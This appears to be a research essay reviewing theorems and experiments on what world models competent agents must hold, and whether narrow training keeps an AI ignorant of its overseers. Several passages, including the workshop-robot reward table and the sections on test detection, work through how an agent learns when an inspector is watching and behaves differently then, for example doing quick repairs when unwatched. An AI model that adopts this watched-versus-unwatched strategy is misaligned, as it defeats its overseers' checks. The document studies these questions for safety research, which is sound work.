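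An upper limit on error is the largest error that a particular proof leaves possible, and every competent agent may be more accurate than that. In a test environment with goals of depth 100, Lu and colleagues found that the older formula allowed an error of about 5.3 percentage points, while theirs allowed 0.67. Cifuentes also showed that the older limit is looser than necessary. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts, but simpler goals give an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 divides the first quantity by 10 and the second by 50.

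The extraction method returns zero for any sufficiently small probability. With 50 attempts, it would return zero for the probability of an inspection whether the agent had never heard of inspections or knew the exact figure. Developers who used it to check for dangerous knowledge could easily mistake an agent that had the knowledge for one that didn't.

How long a robot works also affects whether it can ignore rare inspections and still perform well enough. If the chance of an inspection is 1% per step, a robot that works for 300 steps has a 95% chance of at least one, so it can't safely ignore inspections if they affect its reward. Even if they don't, it may learn about them anyway, since it will encounter about a hundred in 10,000 steps of training.

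A robot whose world model rules out inspections has no reason to hide bad work from them, so even rare inspections would eventually catch that work. But the threat of an inspection wouldn't deter the robot, just as it wouldn't deter one with a short horizon.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

If an agent has no chance at some goal that others could achieve, its δ for that goal is 1, and a theorem that depends on its worst failure gives no limit at all. Richens and colleagues tested whether such agents still reveal an accurate model. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents estimated the transition probabilities from a sequence of random actions and then planned with those estimates. An extraction program that saw only the agents' choices tried to recover the probabilities. With ten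 agents for each amount of training, the average errors were:

| Random actions in training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed some goals completely at every amount of training and every goal depth. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts for an agent without such failures.

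The errors levelled off at greater depths, probably because the agents' own models were inaccurate. Deeper goals let an observer read an agent's model more precisely, but they can't improve the model. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the lowest error in the table.

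The experiment is weak evidence that competence requires a world model, because the researchers gave every agent one. It mainly shows that their extraction method works when its assumptions fail. The agents had also explored at random, with no narrow task to limit what they saw. And the average error can be low even if an agent is badly wrong about a few transitions. The environment had at most 500 possible transitions, and in an average over all 500, errors of 0.5 on ten of them would add only about 0.01.

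Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with 4,000 random steps and looked at transitions separately. The error fell as the goals got deeper for transitions on which the agents had passed the test of competence, but stayed high at every depth for the others. An agent can therefore have a good average while knowing very little about some transitions.

### Scattered failures and concentrated ones

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved a theorem for agents that do badly on some tasks. An agent does badly on a task if its chance of success is more than ζ below the best possible. Let f be an upper limit on the probability of this for a task of depth n. For every action that the agent can reliably use, its choices determine a transition probability, and

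chance that the error is at least φ + ε ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(f(1 − f)). The number ε can be any positive margin.

Suppose an agent falls more than 0.1 short on up to 30% of its tasks. At depth 1,000, φ is about 0.017, and the chance of an error above 0.12 is at most 0.2%. At depth 100, the same formula gives a number above one, so it establishes nothing. Long tasks can again force an unreliable agent to have an accurate model, provided it does badly on fewer than half of them.

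The proof assumes that doing badly on one task makes the agent no more likely to do badly on another. Its mistakes are then scattered among correct choices, so an observer can still see roughly where it switches between options. But a robot whose coarse model leaves out the inspector will tend to fail the tasks that involve the inspector and pass the rest. Because these failures are not independent, the theorem doesn't show that the robot must know about the inspector, even if those tasks are only 5% of the total.

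Khetarpal and colleagues also found that considering fewer actions can improve planning. They used a language model to predict the results of a robot arm's actions in a simulated task with three blocks. When the search covered every action, it found no successful plan within four simulations. When the model first listed the actions that seemed possible and the search covered only those, it succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. But the same pre-trained language model made the predictions both times, so the smaller search used less of the model's knowledge without removing any of it.

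Nayebi, who assumes only a low average failure rate, treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. If the more likely outcome has a probability of ½ + m, and the agent bets on the other with probability w, then

failure rate = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For example, if an inspector will arrive with probability 0.8, then m is 0.3. An agent that bets against the arrival 20% of the time has a failure rate of 0.15. If the probability is only 0.51, an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a failure rate of about 0.04. Close bets therefore reveal little, and the proof sets aside those within some margin γ of even odds. For n attempts and an average failure rate of δ̄, this gives

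average error ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ). With a γ of 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. If the average failure rate is 0.05, the limit approaches 0.075 as the goals get longer and then stops falling. With a limit on the agent's worst failure rate, by contrast, longer goals can reduce the permitted error as far as anyone likes.

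The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose the inspector arrives at 1% of steps, and the robot bets on whether there will be more than zero inspections in 1,000 steps, more than one, and so on up to more than 1,000. A robot that thinks inspections never happen bets "no" every time and is wrong on only ten of the 1,001 bets, so its average failure rate is below 0.01. If the inspector is involved in ten of the environment's 1,000 transitions, and the robot is perfect on the others, its average failure rate across all transitions is below 0.0001. An average score of 99.99% would not show that the robot knew about the inspector.

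### When the agent can't see everything

So far, we have assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Real agents rarely do. For example, a workshop robot might not know whether the inspector is in the next room. If the goals are still about the true state, Cifuentes's limit for partly random agents applies unchanged.

This holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so the only choice that matters is its initial bet on how many will succeed. To bet well, it has to know the odds, but it doesn't need to know where it is or whether it has won. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. Most real jobs have deadlines, so the theorem applies to them less well than its generality suggests.

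Nayebi studied goals about what the agent will observe. Each test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and certain observations that may follow. Yes-or-no bets on a test, like the robot's even-money cards, show at best which outcome is more likely. The agent's choices reveal more when it can either bet on the test or enter a lottery with known odds. With K lotteries spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error in the probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most about 0.21 for an agent with an average failure rate of 0.02, so small failures leave much more room for ignorance here.

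An agent can still fail to notice a rare inspection. The lowest chance of winning among the ten lotteries is 5%, so the agent should choose any of them over a bet on an inspection that has a 1% chance of happening. It would make the same choices if the inspection were impossible.

When an agent can't see everything, it may also have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose the workshop looks the same on two afternoons, but the robot saw the inspector's car arrive on the morning of the first. The chance of a visit in the next hour is 80% on the first afternoon and 20% on the second. A robot that has forgotten the car must treat both afternoons alike, so its failure rate averages at least 0.375 across the two, whatever it bets.

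Nayebi proved the general version of this. If a share q of the test cases require opposite bets in two situations that the agent's memory treats as the same, the average failure rate is at least qc/2, where c is the number defined above. In the example, c is 0.75 and every case is of this kind, so the minimum is 0.375. If only 1% of the cases were of this kind, the minimum would be 0.00375. A robot with an average failure rate of 0.01 could then have forgotten the car entirely, but one with a rate of 0.001 could not.

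### Remembering a hidden change

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) asked when an agent must work out a hidden fact about its environment and remember it. They consider two versions of an environment that look identical at some decision point but require different actions there. Suppose that any good policy reaches this point with probability at least ρ in each version, no later than step T, and that a wrong action there costs at least g in future reward. If the agent comes within

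½ × ρ × γ^T × g

of the best possible value in both versions, where γ is again the discount factor, its memory at that point must differ between them. For a decision that the agent always reaches by step 10, with a γ of 0.9 and a g of 1, the threshold is about 0.17. If the agent reaches it only 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.0017. An agent can therefore do very well overall and still overlook a hidden fact that matters only in rare, distant or unimportant decisions.

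The theorem applies only when no single action is good enough in both versions. If the robot should repair a broken machine whether or not someone is watching through a hidden camera, it doesn't need to know about the camera. But if it earns more from quick repairs when unwatched and from careful repairs when watched, and earlier events reveal whether it is being watched, it must remember those events to do well in both cases.

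Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent knows its goal but not which version it is in, and it can find out only by trying one of the controls.

An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, compared with the 50% it would have achieved by guessing. It had learned contradictory lessons from the two versions, so it didn't settle on a choice and often stayed at the fork or turned back. Three agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. The classifier did no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork. After they had tried an arm and returned, it was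 right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

A second theorem gives conditions under which an observer could also recover the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory. The memory must be enough to estimate the values of extra goals that each test a prediction about the next step. If those estimates are off by at most ε, and the goals cover every distinction the observer cares about, the recovered predictions are off by at most 2ε. Success at the main task doesn't guarantee that the memory meets these conditions. In the experiment, a program that read one agent's memory mispredicted the agent's next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

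The agents with memory still failed up to a quarter of the time, even though the classifier could almost always read the hidden fact from their activity once they had tested the controls. Yamin and colleagues also trained an agent with the same kind of memory and told it whether the controls were swapped. It still failed 22% of the time, so at least some of the failures must have had causes other than ignorance of the controls.

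## Do systems trained on narrow tasks learn only what the task needs?

The theorems describe what a competent agent must know, but training can teach an agent more than that, or leave it with a poorer model than its performance suggests. Researchers have studied this in small networks trained from scratch on one kind of data, such as board-game moves or taxi routes. They know the true state at every step, such as the position on the board or the taxi's location, so they can check whether a network represents it.

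### Othello moves and the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each playable square. The researchers never gave it a board or the rules.

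One version was trained on about 112,000 games between people, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The rate was 0.01% for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain these results, because the network's error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

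Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the networks' internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from that activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on human games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. They also altered the activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information.

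The probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed part of the board on their own. Later researchers reduced this doubt with linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that linear probes do badly at identifying whether a disc is black or white, but are more than 99% accurate at identifying whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

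### A model or a collection of rules?

Researchers then disagreed about how the network computes the board. A 2024 report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule is that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. The report also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and for about three-quarters of them it found a single neuron that detects the pattern almost perfectly.

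Some commenters replied that any method would look like this inside such a network. Replaying a game can take up to 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers, so it must make many small checks at once. Singh and colleagues later automated the search for rules and found that short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well, fewer than half. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) allow that a network can contain a world model and still rely partly on brittle rules.

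For an overseer who hopes that an AI is ignorant, the dispute matters less than it seems, because many small rules can serve as a world model just as well as a single algorithm. However, a collection of rules is more likely to fail in unusual positions that no rule covers.

### Players' skill from chess moves

Othello-GPT learned most from random games, which contain no information about people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million chess games that people had played online. The larger network chose legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

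Karvonen then tested whether the network had learned anything about the players. The network received only moves, but a probe could distinguish players with Elo ratings (a measure of skill based on past results) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

The network also used its estimate of skill. Karvonen measured how its average activity differed between games by strong and weak players, then added this difference to its activity while it played against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. This raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The likely reason is that the network had treated the random moves as weak play and continued in the same style. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Subtracting the difference in ordinary games cut the win rate from 69.6%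 to 11.9%.

A program that only has to win at chess doesn't need to estimate anyone's rating. But a program that predicts human moves does better if it can estimate the player's skill, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen's network learned about people because its data recorded human decisions. Training a workshop robot to imitate the inspector's past verdicts would likewise reward learning about the inspector, even if every verdict concerned a machine.

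It learned only a limited amount about people. The two groups were at least 500 points apart, and a probe estimating exact ratings was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Other networks do their task well with a world model that seems much too coarse. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on routes through Manhattan, with start and end points taken from records of taxi rides. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The first network learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

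Such scores can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that always gives every column a probability of one-seventh doesn't track which discs are on the board, yet its choices are legal in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

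This conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to move the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection beside its destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

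The network made the illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position on the map. The destination was typically 32 moves from the start in the tests, versus nine in training, and the network's routes wandered like the ones it was trained on. When a ride had already been long and the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the network sometimes confused it with another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

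The other two networks really did have coarser maps. The table combines Beckmann and colleagues' measurements with a test by Vafa and colleagues, who forced a detour at 10% of turns by substituting the legal turn that the network considered least likely:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 6% |
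| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 4% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 100% |

The random-walk network had more data than the others, which may explain part of the gap. Network size doesn't explain it, since the second network was just as large. The first column may also make the coarse maps look worse than they are. A linear probe in the 2024 study located the taxi correctly in 91% of examples even for the shortest-route network. The two studies used different methods, and an average over examples gives more weight to busy intersections.

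Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests and coped when the researchers forced unusual moves. The one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as such moves were forced. Good play and good driving cover only a small part of the possible games and routes, so training on good examples alone puts little pressure on a network to learn the rest.

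This is some of the best evidence that narrow training can keep a model coarse. The drawback is that the coarse networks broke down when something unexpected happened. The random-walk network made many mistakes even though its map was accurate, so an AI's mistakes are not a reliable sign of ignorance.

### Orbits without gravity

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

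They then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had been using Newton's law to make its predictions, it should have extended these examples correctly. Instead, it predicted the forces poorly, and a program that searched for a formula to fit those predictions found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's or star's mass. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

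The same study retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one, so the networks had kept enough of the board for their original task. Unlike the probes, which tested what a network's activity contains, this test shows which parts of that content the network readily applies to a new task.

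Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing law of gravity to choices in the original design. That design split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

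The result then depended on how many earlier positions a network received. With 100, a network encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less well (about 0.9). What the first network encoded resembled Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while what the second encoded resembled Newton's explanation of them by a force.

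Either description is enough to predict an orbit, so the task doesn't require a network to learn one in particular. The network with the Kepler-like description was more accurate, but Liu and colleagues expect the force law to work better in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, limiting a network's memory led it to learn the more widely useful description, even though such a limit might seem to keep its knowledge shallow.

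### Why training overshoots or undershoots

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complicated ones, can push a network towards either general structure or shortcuts. Keeping track of the board is simpler than memorising millions of Othello games, so a network may learn more general structure than its training explicitly required. But a shortcut that works on almost all the training data may be simpler still. For example, a robot that needs to know whether the inspector is in might learn only to check whether the lights are on.

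Beckmann and colleagues followed one of their taxi networks through training and saw its world model go from coarse to fine. The network first learned which turns were legal and roughly where the destination was. At that stage, it grouped together intersections that allowed the same turns. It learned to tell individual intersections apart reliably only later, and it got better at handling detours as it did. A world model may therefore be coarse only because training is at an early stage, and developers have a commercial reason to train past that stage.

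Limited capacity is a second influence on what a network learns. A network without room for everything must leave something out, but it may need less room than its designers expect. Beckmann and colleagues' large taxi network could represent 1,600 independent directions at each layer, yet it stored its 4,516 intersections almost entirely within 244 of them. It did this by superposition, which means that the patterns for different intersections overlap. This saves a lot of space, though the network occasionally mixes up intersections as a result. A network with 384 directions could still identify 99.7% of intersections. Similarly, Singh and colleagues note that even single-layer Othello networks encode the board. The report on Othello's heuristics suggests that a smaller network might even have to find a more general method, because it would not have room for so many separate rules.

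Networks also reuse what they compute. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives two reasons why Othello networks keep track of squares that don't affect the next legal move. One is pre-caching, in which a network computes something now because it will help with a later prediction. A robot with a camera, for instance, might record that the inspector's car has arrived because this helps it predict an image several hours later. The other reason is circuit sharing. A network uses the same weights at every step, so a calculation that is useful in some positions also runs in others where it isn't.

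A developer can adjust all three influences, but none of them depends on whether a fact is dangerous. Training keeps or drops the inspector's timetable for the same reasons it keeps or drops the colour of the workshop floor.

### Do more tasks lead to the same model?

Many different internal representations may be good enough for a network with only one task. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that each added task rules some of these out, so networks trained on many tasks should become more alike. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and it is part of their larger claim that AI systems of different kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Value equivalence follows the same logic, since each independent function that a model must update correctly leaves fewer of its numbers free to vary.

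*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a controlled test. The world was a list of 5,075 cities with their coordinates, and the researchers wrote seven geometric tasks about them. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities internally in clearly different ways. Networks trained on several tasks arranged them in more similar ways, even when they had no tasks in common.

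But some tasks, which the researchers call divergent, worked against a shared map. They trained networks on all seven tasks, then tried to add new cities by training further on particular tasks. The divergent tasks kept the new cities from fitting into the existing arrangement and made the networks worse at using them. Adding tasks therefore doesn't always make a network's knowledge more unified.

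Networks can also converge on similar representations when trained on only one task. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs and sizes to predict Othello moves. They looked for a simple transformation that would line up one model's internal activity with another's, and found that the models represented the board in very similar ways. A single task can apparently be demanding enough that different networks learn much the same representation.

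The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues suggests, from a small logic test, that even general systems can have incoherent world models. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved every puzzle about who sits in which of three seats when the clues fixed the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it once seemed, because Beckmann and colleagues showed that a network with an accurate map can fail the same kind of test.

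*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasizes how varied the tasks are and whether they jointly cover the underlying facts. This fits the theorems, which require a system to know about the inspector only when some task depends on the inspector.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to expect a narrow task to keep an AI ignorant. It implies that such a task allows many representations, some of them detailed. The taxi network trained on random walks had a single task, and it learned nearly the whole map.

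### Fine-tuning a broad model for one job

All these networks started with no knowledge. Developers more often make a narrow system by fine-tuning, which means taking a broad model already trained on a vast range of text and training it further on examples of a single job. That model starts with far more knowledge than the job requires, and the question is whether fine-tuning removes any of it.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task probably leaves most of its earlier knowledge in place. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to improve its results on the new examples. If no example involves inspectors, knowing about them never makes a result worse, so nothing pushes the model to forget them. The model may lose some of this knowledge by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. It may also keep knowledge but stop showing it in its answers. Adding one fixed pattern of activity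 to Karvonen's chess network brought back much better play, which shows that the network had not lost the ability.

Heidari and colleagues found that two base models distinguished real users from tests, and this distinction also survived the models' training as assistants. That training was not narrow, but the result shows that a model can keep knowledge relevant to its overseers from one stage of training to the next.

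Yuan and Søgaard also found that earlier training can affect how well a model learns a narrow task. They trained each model on Othello twice, once from scratch and once after it had been trained on ordinary text. With 2,000 random games, the language model GPT-2's top predicted move was illegal 49.2% of the time when it started from scratch and 74.4% when it started from the text-trained version. With the full set of human games, the figures were 5.6% and 13.6%. Both rates fell below 0.1% only with the full set of random games. The effect of the earlier training took a great deal of Othello data to overcome, although the experiment didn't test how much the models still knew about language.

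A developer could avoid the problem by training a narrow model from scratch, or by cutting one out of a broad model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines both methods and finds an obstacle to each. In experiments on an artificial task, networks trained from scratch sometimes needed broad data to learn a narrow skill, because the skill depended on simpler ones that the broad data also taught. A developer who removed all training data outside the target skill could therefore make that skill much harder to learn.

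Cutting a model down is difficult because its skills don't occupy separate parts. Removing the parts that support an unwanted skill can damage the wanted one, and what remains may still contain some of the unwanted skill. The researchers tried adding a training penalty that gathers the desired skills into parts the developer can keep, while the model unlearns its other skills. Developers can also filter the original training data. Both methods change the model's knowledge itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes how the model uses it.

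## How does knowledge of overseers enter through a narrow task?

A developer who trains a narrow system from scratch still has to choose its tasks, reward its successes and correct its mistakes. Each of these can give the system information about its overseers, even if no training example describes them. A capable system can infer more from what it already knows.

### Reward

The workshop robot can ignore an inspector who affects neither the machine nor the reward. Suppose the owner now pays 1 for each repair that counts, instead of for each step that ends with the machine working. The robot must attempt a repair whenever the machine is broken, but it can choose a quick one, which costs 0.2, or a careful one, which costs 0.4. Either gets the machine working 80% of the time. If the inspector is in the room when the repair starts, only a careful repair counts. If the inspector is away, any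 successful repair counts. The average pay per attempt is then:

| | Inspector absent | Inspector present |
|---|---|---|
| Quick repair | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Careful repair | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A robot that tracks the inspector does quick repairs when alone and careful ones when watched. The inspector is present two-sevenths of the time, so this robot's reward averages 0.54 per attempt. A robot with the coarse model, which leaves out the inspector, has to treat both situations alike. Its best option is to repair carefully every time, which earns 0.40. The coarse model now earns about a quarter less reward, so training favours robots that notice the inspector.

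This robot only has to see whether the inspector is in the room. If the inspector judges the finished repair instead, the robot has to predict whether the inspector will be there when the repair is done. A quick repair is the better choice only if the chance of that is below 25%. In the workshop, that chance is 20% if the room starts out empty and 50% if the inspector is already there, so the robot needs to know something about how the inspector comes and goes.

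An inspector who judges every repair by the same standard reveals less to the robot. The robot could learn that careful repairs earn more reward without representing any person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the process that assigns it. But the robot would still have learned what the inspector accepts, which is one of the dangerous kinds of knowledge.

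Scores can also carry information about a judge that has nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small language models, the students, to write lists of invented words or numbers. They gave a second language model, the judge, a liking for one animal, such as elephants, and had it score the lists. The student saw only its own lists and their scores, and the rules for the lists kept out the animal's name. They compared each student with a twin whose judge liked a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid versions of the experiment, they established that the student's preference had moved towards its judge's animal, relative to the twin. In two versions, they removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed, and the effect disappeared.

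The judges of word lists had favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, while the judges of number lists had favoured larger or smaller numbers. The effects were small. The relative likelihood of the two names differed by roughly 7% between twins, and Kim and Choi detected no effect when the judge came from a different model family. The student also acquired the judge's preference without necessarily learning that the judge had it. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward contains no information about the judge just because the judge never appears in the task.

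### Traces of people in the task

Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that tasks that seem independent of people still carry a little information about their human origins. In their example, a city transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task without saying something about how people live and travel. They think even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.

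Sudoku setters, for example, normally publish grids with exactly one solution, and experienced solvers use this fact to rule out any move that would leave two solutions. A program trained on published grids could learn the same shortcut, which depends on the setters' habit rather than the rules of the game.

A model can learn where its training data came from, even when nobody intended it to. Højmark and colleagues describe a 2018 case in which a network trained to find pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

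An AI might also infer what people want from the physical state of their surroundings, a subject of research that Kumar and Garrabrant mention. If a fragile lamp has stood for years beside a busy path through the workshop, people have probably taken care to avoid it, and a robot that maps the room could work this out.

How much an AI learns about its overseers from narrow tasks depends on where the tasks come from. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual world that a program generates by rule to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Garrabrant later gave the example of a program that learns Go. Such a program can learn by playing against itself, whereas Karvonen's chess network learned from games between people and came to estimate the players' skill.

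Most of these traces are about the people who made the task, and they don't reveal when anyone checks the work. They matter more when the same people also judge the answers, like a teacher who writes and marks an exam.

### Feedback on how the work was done

Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people. For example, whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its design. Shah's point is that people reveal something about themselves when they correct an AI's reasoning. This assumes that there is no correct, human-independent way to judge reasoning, so people must rely on their own sense of what good reasoning looks like.

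Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics task by ten but raise it by about 1% in sales or marketing. He invented these figures to illustrate the contrast. Adding the same amount of information could produce both figures. If a physics task contained one unit of information about people and a marketing task contained 900, nine more units would multiply the first by ten and raise the second by 1%.

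An audience member doubted that people could give such feedback without revealing more than they meant to. Even when only solving equations, they might skip steps they find obvious or make typical mistakes. Garrabrant accepted that these side channels exist in theory, but thought a system might do something very useful before they mattered.

Developers still have a practical reason to judge the process. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) concerns models that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice, so a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. The researchers added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones, and the results improved significantly. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained another model to predict this reward where no human critique existed. Both models therefore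 had to learn how people criticise an answer.

### Inference from other facts

Keeping a fact out of the training data helps only if the system can't infer it. Yudkowsky raised this problem about the basement, since most facts are linked to many others. Christiano had a similar worry about his own idea of encouraging honest answers by hiding information about humans. He thought some information would inevitably leak, because anything people make is evidence about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He wrote that a moderate amount might be fine but would make him uncomfortable.

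He also objected that the plan was security through obscurity, which means protecting a system by keeping its design secret. The plan relies on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a learner that keeps getting better at discovering things. He was more hopeful about making the training process too complex to predict, which he compared to keeping a secret key. In the workshop, an inspector who comes every Tuesday depends on the robot not noticing the pattern, but one who rolls a die each morning to decide whether to visit can let the robot know the rule, because it doesn't reveal which days the visits will fall on.

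Christiano thought that hiding information would fail completely against one version of the problem. An AI might learn to translate its own world model into the one a human would have, then answer from the human's model, mistakes included. Training it to answer questions would already give it enough information to do this. But Christiano conceded that hiding information does break the particular arguments he had made in two earlier posts for thinking the problem hard. He would return to the idea if other approaches failed.

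The discussion under his post also considered the difficulty of measuring what a model doesn't know. Developers could train a model, as with Garrabrant's fairer credit scores, until a second network, an adversary, can no longer extract a hidden fact from its internal activity. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already know the fact. Developers could randomize the inspector's timetable for each training run and see whether the adversary can recover it. They can't do this for facts about human nature, because they would have to repeat the training in worlds where people are different. An adversary trained to answer questions about people might learn the facts itself. If it had too little time or computing power for that, it might also miss facts that the model stores in a disguised form.

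Experiments show that language models can combine scattered clues from their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts how Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2024 on examples that each gave only part of the information needed to identify something. The models worked out what it was and used the answer in new tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o first learned facts about invented chatbots, then used them to infer which chatbot had produced examples in its later training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, which fits Christiano's concern that facts become harder to hide from models as the models improve.

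The training data can be very narrow. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then behaved in general as if it lived in that century. It could do this because its earlier training had covered both birds and history. A network trained from scratch on repair records would have far fewer facts to connect.

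### What current models know about tests and graders

Researchers have measured knowledge of overseers mainly in large general models. The results therefore show how much a developer would have to remove from such a model, but are weaker evidence of what a new model would learn from a narrow task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. They asked 12 models, in up to five ways, whether each record came from a test or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

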